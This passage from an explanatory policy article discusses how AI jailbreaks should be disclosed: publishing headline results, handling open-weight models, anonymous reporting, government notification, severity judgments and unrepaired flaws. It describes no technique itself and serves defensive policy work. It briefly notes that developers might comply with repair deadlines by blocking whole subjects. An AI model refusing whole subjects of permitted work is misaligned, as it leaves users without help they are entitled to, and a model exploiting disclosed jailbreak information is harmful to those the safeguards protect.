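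The tester should usually publish the headline result on time and name the two chatbots that are still vulnerable. Attackers would learn where to look, but they would still have to find the technique. The tester shouldn't say what class of technique it is, because AI agents could then search for variants. The technique may have to stay secret indefinitely, since a new model from any of the five companies could be vulnerable again.

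The procedure works less well in this case. It also depends on the tester knowing which companies are affected. A private researcher without a safe harbour might stop after testing one chatbot, for fear of losing more accounts.

#### A flaw in an open-weight model

For an open-weight model, who should be told what, and when, depends largely on whether people can already download it. Before release, the developer can still retrain the model, so a private report and a deadline make sense. If the developer plans to release the model in a week, the deadline has to be shorter than that.

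An embargo does almost nothing to protect people from copies of a model that are already in circulation. The tester should instead tell the companies that run the model for customers, since they can add a classifier, and publish the headline result quickly so that businesses and governments know about the weakness. *Policy Pulse* noted that disclosure programmes also have to account for modified versions, whose makers the original developer may not know.

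Publishing the method would add little for people who already have the model's files, but the method might also work on closed models. The tester should check this before publishing and, if it does work on them, treat the jailbreak as a flaw that several developers share.

### Where the proposals still differ

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak. FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports, but only three of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues examined did. Identity checks make sense for anyone who will receive money or see other people's jailbreaks, but less sense for someone who only wants to send a warning, especially if they fear a ban.

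Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also notify governments at the same time as developers. Officials could then prepare for misuse and notice if a company did nothing. But the suspension of Fable 5 gives researchers and companies reason to be nervous about this. The clearinghouse could make an overreaction less likely by sending its severity rating, including a comparison with weaker models, along with the method. For minor jailbreaks, governments probably need only the statistics.

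There is also no agreement on who should make the final decision on severity. Cattell and colleagues would let the company judge a report first and the finder appeal. Having a clearinghouse rate the jailbreak instead would be fairer to the finder, but would require specialists in fields from software to toxic chemicals. McGregor and colleagues were able to judge reports at DEF CON partly because the right experts were present. They suggested that a company that can't judge reports about a use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

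The largest gap is what happens when a developer ignores every report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope a clearinghouse would give regulators a basis for requiring repairs by a deadline. A law setting such deadlines would have to define "repair" carefully, or developers could comply by blocking whole subjects.
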